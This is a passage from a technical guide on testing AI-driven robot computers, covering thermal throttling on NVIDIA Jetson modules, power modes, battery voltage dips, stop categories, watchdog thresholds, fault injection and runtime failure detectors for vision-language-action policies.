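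A real robot computer may handle heat better. Roy and colleagues cite a test of a Jetson AGX Orin in an outdoor enclosure at 40 °C. The Jetson throttled under an artificial stress program, but not when running an object detector that drew about half as much power.

### Throttling on a real Jetson

In *ThermE*, Lu, Wang and Liu (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter language model for 150 minutes on a Jetson AGX Orin in a chamber heated to 48 °C. For the first 22 minutes, the clocks stayed at their normal speeds while the chip warmed to more than 98 °C. The GPU clock then fell by 6.7 percent, and the CPU clock fell by 3.5 percent about a minute and a half later. Further cuts followed in stages. The clocks returned to full speed only after a restart.

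Between 20 and 25 minutes into the run, the model's response times were only 7 percent above the reference level. From 45 minutes onward, the time to the first token was 2.43 times the reference level, while the time for each later token was 1.11 times the reference level. If the illustrative robot's inference slowed by a factor of 2.43, it would take 219 ms, and the reaction time would be 501 ms, over the 350 ms budget. With a factor of 1.11, the reaction time would be 263 ms, which is within the budget. A language model's slowdown can't show which factor would apply to a robot policy, so the maker has to measure the policy's own slowdown.

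The experiment shows that a short soak test can miss harmful throttling. A 20-minute test would have found no throttling, and a 30-minute test would have found only a harmless amount. The Orin took 22 minutes to throttle and the simulated chip took about one minute, probably because a real heat sink and the air and metal around it store far more heat. An enclosure with a time constant of 20 minutes takes an hour to complete 95 percent of its temperature rise and 92 minutes to complete 99 percent.

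The team should run the test until temperature, clock speed and latency have all leveled off, and for at least as long as the robot will ever work without a break. The team should then let the robot cool without restarting it and check that it returns to full speed. If it doesn't, a robot that slows down in the afternoon heat could stay slow all evening, and the maker would have to schedule a restart or fix the cause.

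The soak test has to record CPU timing as well as GPU timing, because the two share cooling. When Lu and colleagues loaded only the GPU, the CPU warmed by 0.86 °C for each degree the GPU warmed.

Counting throttling events is a poor substitute for measuring latency. At 65 °C, the Orin first throttled after 63 s with its standard settings. With the researchers' own controller, which predicts temperatures and adjusts clocks and workload, it throttled sooner, after 30 s, but missed its response-time targets in 5.7 percent of cases instead of 31.4 percent. The illustrative robot's computer can also throttle without missing its target, since it can lose up to 37 percent of its speed before inference reaches the 143 ms limit.

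### Power modes

A power mode limits a module's consumption by capping its clock speeds and switching off some of its processors. *Cross-Platform Scaling of Vision-Language-Action Models from Edge to Cloud GPUs* (Taherin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested five VLAs on an AGX Orin in four power modes. The last column of the table is the number of GPU clusters multiplied by their clock speed, a rough measure of arithmetic capacity.

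| Mode | CPU cores | GPU clusters | GPU clock | Relative GPU capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | 12 | 8 | 1,301 MHz | 100% |
| 50 W | 12 | 8 | 829 MHz | 64% |
| 30 W | 8 | 4 | 625 MHz | 24% |
| 15 W | 4 | 3 | 421 MHz | 12% |

Lowering the power budget from 50 to 30 W, a 40 percent cut, reduces GPU capacity by 62 percent. Taherin and colleagues found that this step slowed models particularly sharply, especially those that need a lot of arithmetic. Models limited by memory bandwidth should slow less, because the memory clock stays the same in the top three modes. If the illustrative robot's inference took 90 ms in MAX mode and its speed fell in proportion to GPU capacity, inference would take 141 ms at 50 W, just within the robot's limit, and 375 ms at 30 W.

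Those measurements say nothing about sustained speed, because each is an average of 100 calls after a short warm-up. The fastest VLA took about 0.29 s per call on the Orin, so its whole test lasted 29 s. (The paper labels its latencies as milliseconds, but its throughput figures show that they are seconds.)

Lowering the power limit can affect different parts of the computer at different steps. According to NVIDIA's *Jetson Thor Product Family*, switching the T5000 from 120 to 90 W reduces its GPU clusters from ten to six. Going from 90 to 70 W leaves the GPU's limits unchanged but lowers the maximum CPU clock from 2,601 to 1,998 MHz. A policy that spends much of its time preparing images on the CPU could slow down more at 70 W than a test of the network alone would suggest.

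MAXN mode removes these limits, but it is not necessarily the fastest mode, because it can push the module over its power budget and cause the hardware to slow the clocks. NVIDIA describes MAXN as experimental and advises against long, heavy use. A latency measured during a short run in MAXN is therefore weak evidence of the latency of a robot that works all day.

A faster computer can use less energy for the same work. In *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured π0's power consumption with a physical power meter.

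| Computer | Time per call | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson AGX Orin | 921 ms | 1.87 kJ |
| Jetson Thor | 246 ms | 1.28 kJ |
| RTX 4090 desktop card | 102 ms | 2.40 kJ |

The ratios are more useful than the totals, which depend on the length of the run. The Thor used 31 percent less energy than the Orin but finished each call almost four times as fast, so it drew about 2.6 times as much power while working. It would produce more heat than the Orin if both ran without pause, but less if both made the same number of calls per minute, ignoring the power each draws when idle. A team therefore has to measure power at the call rate the robot will use.

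### Peaks and averages

Temperature depends mainly on average power over many seconds, but much shorter peaks can exceed electrical limits. On the T5000, NVIDIA limits the GPU to an average of 100 W and an instantaneous peak of 120 W. If the GPU exceeds either limit, the hardware throttles the CPU and GPU clocks to 50 percent.

Suppose a policy draws 130 W for 30 ms of every 100 ms and 40 W for the rest. Its average draw is 67 W, below 100 W, so the chip may stay cool, but the peaks exceed the instantaneous limit. If the chip then halved its clocks and inference time doubled to 180 ms, the illustrative robot's reaction time would be 423 ms and it would fail its stopping test even on a cold morning.

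Short power peaks are plausible because the load varies within each call to the policy. On three NVIDIA computers, Zhou and colleagues found that π0's language model typically kept more than 90 percent of the GPU's processing units busy, while its action generator used only 20 to 40 percent. A power log with one reading a second would miss a 30 ms peak. The Jetson Thor counts overcurrent events, so the team should record these counts before and after each test and investigate any increase.

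### Voltage dips and weak batteries

When the motors draw a large current, the voltage of the battery they share with the computer falls:

voltage = voltage without load − current × resistance

The resistance includes that of the battery and the cables, and it rises when the battery is cold. Suppose the illustrative robot lifts a crate while accelerating up a ramp, and the motors draw 80 A. A warm, charged battery supplies 25 V without load and has a total resistance of 0.05 Ω, so the voltage falls to 21 V. A cold, nearly empty battery might supply 21 V without load and have a total resistance of 0.12 Ω, so the voltage would fall to 11.4 V. If the computer's voltage converter needs at least 12 V, the computer may restart while the robot is on the ramp.

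The computer makes the dip slightly worse because its converter draws more current as the voltage falls. To supply 100 W, a converter draws about 4 A at 25 V but more than 8 A at 12 V. Braking can raise the voltage instead, because the motors act as generators and push current back into the battery, which may be unable to absorb it when full. The test should therefore include hard braking on a full battery as well as lifting and accelerating on a low one.

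Bench tests miss these faults when the computer runs from a wall adapter. The adapter supplied with NVIDIA's Thor developer kit delivers up to 140 W and cuts power if the current gets too high. NVIDIA does not guarantee the kit's performance or stability with any other supply. A robot maker has to qualify its own battery, converter and cables, and can't reuse the kit's test results.

Electrical and thermal faults can also look alike. In the forum thread *Max ambient temperature for Orin AGX Dev Kit 60W*, a user reports that an AGX Orin developer kit drawing 50 to 60 W crashed at 48 °C without throttling first. The reply suggests power consumption as a possible cause. To tell them apart, the team has to measure voltage at the computer's input with an instrument fast enough to catch a dip of a few milliseconds. The instrument should have its own power supply, because a log on the robot's computer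 may lose the last moments before a crash.

The team should test low temperatures separately. According to a reply in *Power-On Feasibility of Jetson Orin NX at –40°C Ambient Temperature*, the module hangs early in startup at −40 °C. A robot that works in a freezer may run well while its computer is warm, then fail to start after a night switched off. The team should leave the robot off at the lowest permitted temperature until it has cooled fully, then start it and immediately run the task that draws the most current.

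### Why locked clocks and a full-speed fan mislead

Researchers often lock the clock speeds and run the fan at maximum so that their measurements vary less. *LoopQ* ran the Jetson Thor this way. This is sensible for comparing two models, but the measurements are misleading as evidence for a safety case unless the robot will ship with the same settings.

A computer with adjustable clocks slows down under light load and needs time to speed up again. By default, the Jetson Thor raises its memory clock when programs use more than 30 percent of the available bandwidth and lowers it when they use less than 20 percent. Its configuration also allows 5 ms for a group of CPU cores to wake from the deepest idle state. The first call after the robot has waited for an instruction may include these delays. Locking the clocks at their maximum removes the delays from the measurement, but it can also raise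 the idle power and make the chip hotter than it would be in service, so the measurements may be too low or too high.

Thermal resistance measured with the fan at full speed is too low for slower fan speeds. The Thor's standard profile runs the fan at 1,750 revolutions a minute while the chip is cool and raises the speed to 5,371 as the average of several temperature readings approaches the limit. On their laptop, Roy and colleagues fitted a thermal resistance of 2.8 °C/W with the largest detector, when the fan reached 5,464 revolutions a minute, and 3.3 °C/W with the smallest, when it reached only 2,782. Fan speed probably explains the difference, which amounts to 7 or 8 °C at 15 W.

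Thermal protection can throttle a processor even when its clocks are locked, so the team has to record the actual clock speeds throughout the test, not just the settings. NVIDIA's real-time version of Linux turns off automatic CPU and GPU clock scaling by default, so results from the standard version may not apply to it.

### The thermal soak test

The soak test runs the release build on the finished robot, with its own battery, covers and fan settings. The team varies the conditions below.

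| Condition | How to create it | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Closed enclosure | Fit the final covers, filters and cable seals | Air around the heat sink that is much hotter than the room |
| Highest air temperature | Use a heated chamber and measure the air beside the robot | Throttling, or a slow return to full speed |
| Sunlight | Shine lamps on the enclosure, or add a heater inside | Extra heat that the chamber does not supply |
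| Worst task | Find the tasks with the hottest chip and the largest current peak | Local hot spots and power limits |
| Blocked or failed fan | Cover the vents, then repeat with the fan unplugged | Whether the robot reacts before the computer resets |
| Low battery | Start near the lowest permitted charge, warm and then cold | Voltage dips and restarts |

Sunlight can add more heat than the computer does. Direct sun delivers about 1,000 W/m², so a dark lid of 0.1 m² might absorb 90 W. Much of that escapes to the outside air, but the rest warms the enclosure. A warehouse robot that waits beside a glass door or an open loading bay may need testing for solar heating even though its maker sells it for indoor use.

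Testing every combination takes too long. Six conditions with two settings each give 64 combinations, which at three hours per test would take eight days without a break. A more practical plan is to change one condition at a time to learn its effect, then run a hot test and a cold test that combine conditions. The hot test has a closed enclosure, the highest air temperature, sunlight and the task that heats the chip most. The cold test has the lowest air temperature, a low battery and the task with the largest current peak. If the maker expects the battery to run low in hot weather, the hot test should end with a low battery too.

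A robot passes the fan-failure test if it detects the fault and reaches a safe state, whereas tests inside the operating envelope require every command to arrive on time. On the AGX Orin, software throttling begins at 99 °C, stronger hardware throttling follows as a last resort, and the computer resets when a sensor exceeds 105 °C. The robot has to stop before that reset, or it will still be moving when its policy stops running.

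Throughout each test, the team logs the following on one clock:

- the latency of every policy call and the age of every command;
- the actual CPU, GPU and memory clock speeds;
- every temperature sensor on the chip, and the air temperature inside and outside the enclosure;
- the voltage and current at the computer's input;
- fan speed and the overcurrent counters.

It then repeats the stopping trials at the hottest point, because an average over the whole soak would include the faster calls from the cool start and make the robot look safer than it is.

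The result also needs a margin. The AGX Orin's temperature sensors can be wrong by 3 °C, so if a chip's peak reading is 97 °C in the test, a chip in another robot may throttle under the same conditions. According to the design guide, makers should also allow for differences between modules. A peak reading of 96 °C or less allows only for the sensor error, and dust and fan wear will reduce the margin over the years. Testing several robots helps, particularly if they come from different production batches, because the contact between the module and its heat sink can vary.

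### What the robot can do when it gets hot

Some responses keep the computer cool, and others make the robot safe while the computer is slow.

| Response | Benefit | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cap the load | Less heat from the same policy | New images reach the policy less often |
| Switch to a smaller model | Less heat and usually shorter calls | Less accurate, and needs its own tests |
| Slow the robot | More time to react | Less work done, and the computer may stay hot |
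| Stop | Removes the danger from the robot's own movement | Unsuitable for a robot that needs the policy to balance |

Roy and colleagues compared several ways of limiting the use of the large detector. The table gives their results in 55 °C air. Agreement measures how closely the detections match those of the large detector, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Rule | Deadlines missed | Time throttled | Agreement |
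|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the large detector | 87.7% | 75.5% | 1.000 |
| Switch down when latency rises | 32.3% | 36.3% | 0.929 |
| Cap its use at a level tuned for 45 °C | 31.2% | 31.0% | 0.902 |
| Avoid it when the chip reads 88 °C or more | 29.0% | 0% | 0.899 |
| Avoid it when a forecast predicts 88 °C or more | 25.1% | 0% | 0.883 |
| Always use the smallest detector | 0% | 0% | 0.695 |

The fixed cap prevented throttling at 45 °C but not at 55 °C, so a maker that relies on a cap has to tune it at the hottest permitted temperature. When the simulated chip had 20 percent more thermal resistance, it throttled for up to 29 percent of the mission under the 88 °C rule. The forecast still prevented throttling, but the researchers had given it the new chip's correct thermal values and had not retuned the 88 °C rule, so the comparison favors the forecast.

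The best rule depends on the deadline. When Roy and colleagues allowed 25 percent more time, the rule based only on latency missed 1 percent of deadlines at 55 °C. It also produced more accurate on-time results than the forecast-based rule, because the smaller detectors were fast enough even on a throttled chip. A robot with time to spare may not need to avoid throttling.

For the illustrative robot, capping the load would mean calling the policy less often. Suppose its chip has the thermal values in the worked example, draws 5 W when idle and draws another 20 W during each call. With a 90 ms call every 100 ms, it averages 23 W and would head for 101 °C in 55 °C air. With a call every 190 ms, it averages 14.5 W and settles at 84 °C. The wait for a new image grows, however, and the reaction time becomes

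190 + 33 + 90 + 10 + 20 = 343 ms

This is within the 350 ms budget, but a call that takes 10 ms longer than usual would exceed it. Lowering the speed to 0.8 m/s as well as applying the cap raises the budget to 550 ms and restores a useful margin.

A smaller policy, loaded in advance, has to pass the same stopping trials as the main one, because it could meet its deadlines and still detect less. The smallest detector never missed a deadline, but its agreement was 0.695, and on a real robot some of what it failed to detect could be people.

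Changing the power mode is less useful as an emergency measure. On the Jetson Thor, switching to a mode with different active GPU clusters requires a restart, so the robot can't do it while driving. Before release, the maker should choose a mode that suits the hottest permitted conditions.

The simplest response to an overheating chip is for a wheeled robot to stop, provided it is not holding a crate over someone. The temperature that triggers the stop should be low enough to allow for sensor error, and the robot should wait until the chip is well below that temperature before moving again. Otherwise it may stop and start every half-minute, like the throttling chip in the worked example. A balancing robot needs to act sooner, while its policy is still fast enough to bring it to a stable position.

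Some computers for safety-critical vehicles avoid one cause of unexpected slowdowns by not using hardware-based thermal throttling. *Thermal Management*, a guide to NVIDIA's DriveOS vehicle software, states that safety builds do not support it, though engineers can configure a thermal shutdown. Without throttling, the cooling has to handle the full load in the worst conditions. If the cooling fails, the vehicle needs another way to reach a safe state before the computer shuts down.

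## Testing recovery from faults

Even a well-tested computer will eventually hang, crash or lose power on some robot in service. Recovery tests check what the robot does when this happens. Recovery has four steps, and a test should time each one separately. The robot detects the fault, reaches a safe state, restores the part that failed, and resumes work only when it has permission. People are at risk mainly during the first two steps, which on a wheeled robot should take less than a second in total. Restoring the system can take minutes without endangering anyone, as long as the robot stays where it is.

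### Stop categories

The usual safe state is a standstill. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to reach it, and Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarizes them for the company's arms.

| Category | How the robot stops | Motor power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It cuts motor power at once | Off |
| 1 | It brakes under control, then cuts the power | Off |
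| 2 | It brakes under control | On |

A category 0 stop suits a fixed arm because it depends least on software. A switch opens and the brakes close, even if every program on the robot has crashed. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* explains that the brakes have to engage as the switch opens because inertia would otherwise keep the joints turning. However, each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path and hit something beside it. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, the company's arms use category 0 when they exceed a safety limit or when a safety-related part of the control system fails. A category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path, but only if the controller works until the arm stops moving.

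wenglor's *Stop Category* states that category 2 may not be used to shut a machine down in the event of danger. This is a problem for robots that need motor power to stay upright.

A category 1 stop suits the illustrative robot. The motor controller brakes at 2 m/s² for half a second, then cuts the power, and mechanical brakes hold the wheels and the arm. If the motor controller fails, the robot falls back on a category 0 stop. In both cases, the gripper has to keep holding the crate without power.

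### Safe states for a robot that balances

A walking humanoid falls if it loses power, so its safe state in the cell that Ding and colleagues built is a balanced standstill. The robot can hold that state only while its motors have power and its balancing policy works. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the stop to a category 1 stop, but they have not established whether the robot ever removes the power. If it never does, the stop is closer to category 2. ISO's standard for balancing robots is still a committee draft.

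One solution is to lower the robot until it can no longer fall, then cut the power. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a new humanoid from Agility Robotics that drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner. A simpler method is damping, in which the motors resist movement without following any target. According to Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, the emergency stop button on its legged robot RBQ puts all the joints into high damping. The company tells users to allow up to about 1 m for safety-related stops on flat ground, and more on slopes.

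Some published advice would be dangerous to follow on a humanoid working near people. UniLabSim's *Hardware Safety Layers*, a guide to running trained policies on real robots, recommends an operator button that disables motor torque instantly "regardless of state". The guide refers to tools for the Unitree G1, a humanoid. Cutting the G1's torque may be acceptable when it hangs from a safety line in a laboratory, but it would collapse if it were standing unsupported.

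A legged robot's fallback controller has to do more than freeze the joints. If the stop command comes while one foot is in the air, the controller has to put that foot down first. It also has to limit how hard it brakes, because braking too hard can itself topple the robot.

Sun and colleagues tested a fallback controller on a simulated G1. It brings the robot to an upright stance with its arms in a set position, regardless of nearby objects. In most unsafe stops, the feet stayed still and the upper body hit something. The risk was highest while the robot was picking up or putting down an object. A test that triggers stops only while the robot walks in open space would miss these collisions.

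Floor friction also affected Sun and colleagues' network for predicting unsafe stops, which recognized 89 percent of the unsafe states under the default simulation settings but only 75 percent with higher friction. On a grippy floor, the feet could not slip a little to absorb the stop, so the robot tipped over their edges. The stopping tests should therefore include the grippiest floor in the operating envelope as well as the most slippery.

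Such a network can trigger the switch from the policy to the fallback, but it misses some unsafe states and wrongly flags some safe ones. At its most cautious setting in simulation, it detected 99.4 percent of unsafe states and wrongly flagged 38 percent of safe ones. At a more balanced setting, it detected 94 percent and wrongly flagged 6 percent. In five recorded runs on the physical robot, it detected 94.1 percent and wrongly flagged 30 percent.

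Accuracy above 99 percent does not show that the risk-reduction requirements of SIL 2 are met, although Sun and colleagues argue that it does. Their figure comes from simulation, at a setting that would interrupt the robot constantly. It is also the share of states labeled correctly, whereas a safety integrity level covers failure of the complete function, including the computer, the sensors and the fallback controller.

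Once the fallback takes over, it should stay in control until the robot is in its safe state, because two controllers that alternate can destabilize a robot that either could control alone. The fallback also has to track the robot's posture while the policy is still in control, so that it starts from current data. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) argues that teams should define approved exit states before the robot goes to work. For the illustrative robot, this would mean listing exit states separately for driving, lifting, holding a raised crate and standing on a ramp.

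### Stored energy for a controlled stop

If the main battery fails, a controlled stop needs energy from somewhere else. The amount is

stored energy = average power × time ÷ efficiency

Suppose a humanoid's motors, balance computer and sensors draw 600 W on average during a stop. In Ding and colleagues' tests, the G1 took up to 1.3 s to reach a stable standstill. If this larger robot takes as long and then needs 3 s to kneel, it needs power for 4.3 s. At 80 percent efficiency, the reserve is

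600 × 4.3 ÷ 0.8 = 3,225 J

This is less than one watt-hour. A capacitor can supply it as its voltage falls from V₁ to V₂:

capacitance = 2 × energy ÷ (V₁² − V₂²)

To kneel on backup power, the robot needs about 6.4 farads of capacitance, discharged from 48 to 36 V. A bank of large capacitors can supply this without a second battery. There is a strong reason to kneel rather than stay upright, because standing for ten minutes at half the power would take 70 times as much energy.

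Peak power may be harder to supply than the total energy. If catching a stumble takes 2 kW at 40 V, the capacitor bank has to deliver 50 A, and an internal resistance of 0.1 Ω would lower its voltage by another 5 V. Capacitors also lose capacity with age, so the team should repeat the test with a bank at the end of its rated life. Synapticon's *Safety for Humanoid Robots* advertises active stabilization even during a power loss. A maker buying such a system should ask how many seconds the stabilization lasts and under what load.

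The illustrative robot needs far less reserve energy because springs can close its brakes and the reserve only has to run the motor controller for about a second. At 10 W, that takes about 10 J. The team should still check that the spring brakes do not stop the robot so abruptly that it throws its load.

### Setting the watchdog

A watchdog is an independent timer that triggers a safe response when an expected signal does not arrive in time. The illustrative robot's watchdog runs on its motor controller and checks the command age. In normal operation, a command is oldest just before the next one replaces it:

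100 + 33 + 90 + 10 = 233 ms

The 350 ms budget less 20 ms for the motors leaves 330 ms, so the threshold must lie between 233 and 330 ms.

The 5 ms clock difference from the latency example lowers the upper limit of that range to 325 ms. If the controller checks a command's age only every 10 ms, it may also detect an old command up to 10 ms late, so the highest safe setting is 315 ms.

A low threshold makes the robot stop for ordinary variation in timing. When calls normally start every 100 ms, the longest single call that the watchdog allows is the threshold minus 143 ms. The table assumes that the clocks agree and uses the distribution from the latency example, in which the slowest call in a minute typically takes about 105 ms, with a spread of 4 ms.

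| Threshold | Longest call tolerated | Stops caused by ordinary slow calls |
|---|---|---|
| 240 ms | 97 ms | At least one in nearly every minute |
| 260 ms | 117 ms | About three an hour |
| 280 ms | 137 ms | About one in 50 hours |
| 315 ms | 172 ms | Practically none |

If an attendant needs two minutes to reset the robot after each stop, the robot loses six minutes an hour at a threshold of 260 ms, or a tenth of its working time. This threshold adds no protection that the stopping calculation requires. The last row extrapolates far beyond the data, so in practice other faults would determine how often the robot stops.

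A lost call raises the age to 333 ms, and no setting in the range lets the robot keep driving after that. To allow it, the maker has to change something else, such as the speed. At 0.8 m/s, the budget is 550 ms and the highest safe threshold is 515 ms. The robot could then keep driving after losing two calls in a row, which raises the age to 433 ms.

The watchdog has to check the age of the image used to compute each command, not just whether commands arrive. If the policy hangs and a helper program keeps resending its last command, a timer that only checks for arrival won't detect the fault. The watchdog's response matters as much as its time threshold. UniLabSim's guide allows the controller to hold the last known safe target when commands stop. This can work for an arm in free space, but if the last command was a wheel speed, the robot will keep driving without reacting to its surroundings.

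### Why the monitor needs its own hardware

A watchdog is useful only if it still works when the policy fails. If the policy's computer and the watchdog each fail in one hour out of 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in a million hours. If a single voltage converter powers both and fails once in 10,000 hours, they fail together about 100 times as often.

A problem in any part that the policy and the watchdog share can disable both. Examples are a burst of work on a shared processor, a shortage of shared memory, or a voltage dip on a shared power rail. The fallback controller also needs to be separate from the policy, because detecting a fault won't stop the robot if the controller has crashed too. Its sensors also need to work without the policy's computer.

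Separate parts can still fail together because of heat, vibration or a common design error. In the Siemens reference calculation that Ding and colleagues cite, the engineers conservatively assume that 10 percent of failures in redundant parts have a common cause. UniLabSim's guide places its safety layer in a program on the robot's computer, between the policy and the motor driver. That is a good place to reject bad commands, but if the same computer runs the policy, the program cannot also be the final protection against a hang.

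A failed watchdog may go unnoticed for months, because the robot behaves normally until the policy also fails. The robot should therefore test the watchdog at every start, before the shift begins. The policy withholds its commands for half a second while the wheels are on the floor and the path is clear, and the robot confirms that its brakes engage.

### NVIDIA's safety hardware

Some robot computers now include separate safety hardware. In *Inside NVIDIA Halos for Robotics* (2026), NVIDIA describes the IGX Thor, a module with the same number of CPU cores and the same memory size and bandwidth as the Jetson T5000. The IGX Thor adds a "safety island", a small processor with its own power, clocks, inputs and outputs, physically isolated from the main computing area. Other circuits monitor clocks, voltages and temperatures, and a watchdog monitors GPU execution. Software called Halos Core collects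 hardware errors and passes them to the safety island and to a separate safety microcontroller. In one configuration, AI programs run under Linux in one virtual machine while safety programs run under QNX, a real-time operating system, in another.

The same source describes a system that supervises vehicles with fixed cameras in a building and discards events with old timestamps. If a camera is blocked or the lighting changes too much for the AI to be reliable, the program on the safety island returns the vehicle to a safe operating state.

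In the example, an automated forklift loads trailers. Its own sensors mistake cargo and trailer walls for obstacles, so the system turns off the forklift's onboard protection while the loading area is empty and turns it back on when a worker enters. This creates a new fault to test, because the forklift could keep driving without protection if its link to the system fails while the protection is off. Permission to turn off the protection should expire within a fraction of a second unless the system keeps renewing it, and testers should cut the link while the protection is off.

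The figures and safety levels are NVIDIA's own claims, including more than 22,000 safety mechanisms and a safety island that is "SIL 3 capable". A designer may be able to use such a part in a SIL 3 function, but a robot containing it has not necessarily reached that level. NVIDIA reports that the testing organization TÜV Rheinland inspected the forklift's safety concept, which is an earlier stage than certifying a finished vehicle. Halos Core was available only through early access, and the robotics middleware was not yet for safety applications. Agility is building the platform into its system for detecting people, but the announcement contains no test results from a robot.

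A maker using the IGX still has to hang the GPU, overheat the module and lower its main supply voltage, confirming each time that the safety island stops the robot. A maker using an ordinary Jetson can't rely on NVIDIA's claims for the IGX and needs a separate microcontroller or safety controller.

### The fault-injection list

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose. The list below gives the main faults for the illustrative robot, with the watchdog set to 315 ms.

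| Fault | How to cause it | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen camera | Repeat one image, first with its old timestamp and then with new ones | Brake when the age passes 315 ms, or when an image check finds exact repeats |
| Delayed camera | Add 50 ms, then 100 ms | Keep driving at 50 ms and brake at 100 ms |
| Invalid output | Send values that are not numbers, are far out of range or jump suddenly | Reject the command and brake if no valid one follows in time |
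| Dead process | Kill the policy while the robot drives and lifts | Brake, restart the policy and wait for a reset |
| Hung graphics chip | Run a GPU program that never finishes | Brake, although the policy's process still exists |
| Lost network | Unplug the link to the motor controller, then the link to the fleet server | Brake for the first; for the second, finish the movement and wait |
| Power cut in mid-motion | Cut the computer's supply, then the whole battery, with a crate raised | Brake, hold the arm and keep the gripper closed |
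| Corrupted file at restart | Change one byte of the weights, or cut the power during an update | Keep the motors off, or load an earlier tested build |

The team has to repeat some faults in several forms. For example, if a frozen camera's driver attaches a new timestamp to an old image, every command looks fresh and the watchdog never acts. Two identical images in a row are a sign of a frozen camera, because sensor noise makes real images nearly always differ slightly. The team also tests camera delays on both sides of the watchdog's threshold. With 50 ms of extra delay, the command age peaks at 283 ms and the robot should keep working. With 100 ms, it peaks at 333 ms, which is over the threshold, so the watchdog should act.

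UniLabSim's guide has three tests for the layer between policy and motors, to run before connecting any motors. The tester sends a value that is not a number, sends a joint target beyond the permitted range, and cuts the policy's feed during a run. In the second test, the layer should move the target to the nearest limit. This is reasonable for a target slightly out of range, but a flipped bit can produce an enormous value, and limiting that value yields a command that looks valid and sends the arm to the end of its travel. Correcting small excesses and rejecting large ones is safer. The layer has to check for invalid numbers first, because testing whether such a value is above or below a limit always returns false, so the limiting step can leave it unchanged.

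The team should inject each fault while the robot is doing its most demanding tasks and its computer is hot and heavily loaded. It should also combine a fault with one that is already present but hidden, for example by disabling the watchdog and then killing the policy, to find out whether anything else would stop the robot. If nothing would, the watchdog's startup test becomes part of the safety argument.

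### Measuring each step

The time of the fault within the control cycle affects the result. The worst moment to kill the policy is just after a new command arrives. That command is then 33 + 90 + 10 = 133 ms old, so the watchdog waits another 182 ms before it reaches 315 ms. Allowing for clock error, the checking interval and the motors, braking begins within

182 + 5 + 10 + 20 = 217 ms

The robot then needs 0.5 s to stop. In total, it takes up to 0.717 s and moves up to 0.217 + 0.25 = 0.467 m. An automatic rig that always kills the policy just before a new command is due would measure about 0.1 s less, so the rig should kill the policy at random times.

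| Measurement | From | To | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection time | Kill signal | Braking order | 197 ms |
| Time to safe state | Kill signal | Wheels and arm at rest, crate held | 717 ms |
| Distance moved | Position at the kill signal | Position at rest | 0.47 m |
| Restart time | Robot at rest | Policy loaded and checked | Set by the work, such as 60 s |
| Unwanted movement | Robot at rest | Permission to resume | None |

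As in the power tests, a separately powered instrument should record the times. The team should report the slowest trial for each fault and compare it with the calculated limit. If a trial exceeds the limit, the calculation contains an error, even if the robot stopped far from anyone.

Ding and colleagues tested link loss by breaking the connection between the safety controller and the G1. They switched off the radio access point, disconnected an antenna, unplugged a network cable or stopped the safety controller. In all 12 trials, the robot reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 s without falling. They describe this as matching the sum of the watchdog time, at most 192 ms, and the stopping time, at most 1.0 s. That sum is at most 1.19 s, so the slowest trial took slightly longer. Twelve trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 22 percent.

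Restart time has no direct safety limit, but a robot that blocks a fire exit for ten minutes while it restarts is a hazard. The measured time should cover everything from loading the operating system to warming up the policy, with the other programs already running where that applies.

Testers can easily miss a robot that starts moving again when it shouldn't, because they tend to stop recording once it stops. Old commands may still be waiting in a message queue, the motor controller may hold the rest of an action chunk, and a fleet server may resend the last task. Any of these could move the robot as soon as the power returns, perhaps while a technician is reaching into it. The test should leave old commands in every queue, restore the system and record any movement for several minutes.

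In Ding and colleagues' cell, the stop lasts until an operator clears the cause and confirms this on a screen. MiR's mobile robots resume by themselves once their protective field has been clear for two seconds. The difference is reasonable, because a scanner can confirm that a person has left, but a computer that has just crashed can't confirm that it is working properly. A sensible rule for the illustrative robot would be that it resumes automatically after one late command, once commands have been fresh for two seconds, but needs a person to reset it after a restart or a third stop within an hour. The reset should only allow the robot to accept a new command, without starting any movement.

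### When the computer works but the task fails

A policy can also fail when every command is on time, for example by closing the gripper beside a crate or putting the crate on the wrong shelf. No watchdog detects these failures, and restarting the computer won't fix them. The robot has to detect that the task failed, then try again, try a different movement or call for help. Some events involve both late commands and failed tasks, such as when a crate falls because a gripper command was late. The team should therefore log command age alongside task results, so that it doesn't retrain the policy when a slow chip caused the failure.

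Most of the recent detectors of task failure compute a score during the task and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a simple way to set the threshold. The team records the highest score in each of a set of successful runs. With 99 runs and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the threshold is the 95th lowest of these scores. A new successful run then has at most a 5 percent chance of setting off an alarm, if it takes place under the same conditions as the 99.

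That condition often fails in practice. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues found in *SAFECAST* (2026) that thresholds set on ordinary runs became unreliable when the lighting, the clutter or the wording of the instruction changed. On a physical robot running π0, adding runs with such changes to the training and calibration data raised the detector's F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed failures and false alarms. But the policy failed so often that a detector that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73.

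Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained a small network to read a VLA's internal values. From each failed run, they used only the part before the failure began, so that the network would learn to recognize an approaching failure. It added 0.12 ms to a 54 ms call. Their calibration looks for an alarm threshold that keeps false alarms within a set limit and catches a minimum share of failures in time. It gives no threshold if the data can't support both, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the target. On familiar tasks, both requirements were met in every run that received a threshold. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40 to 86 percent of the runs with a threshold, compared with at most 21 percent for the older methods.

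On a physical robot performing a task new to the detector, the detector still caught only 26 percent of failures by the time they began, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 percent.

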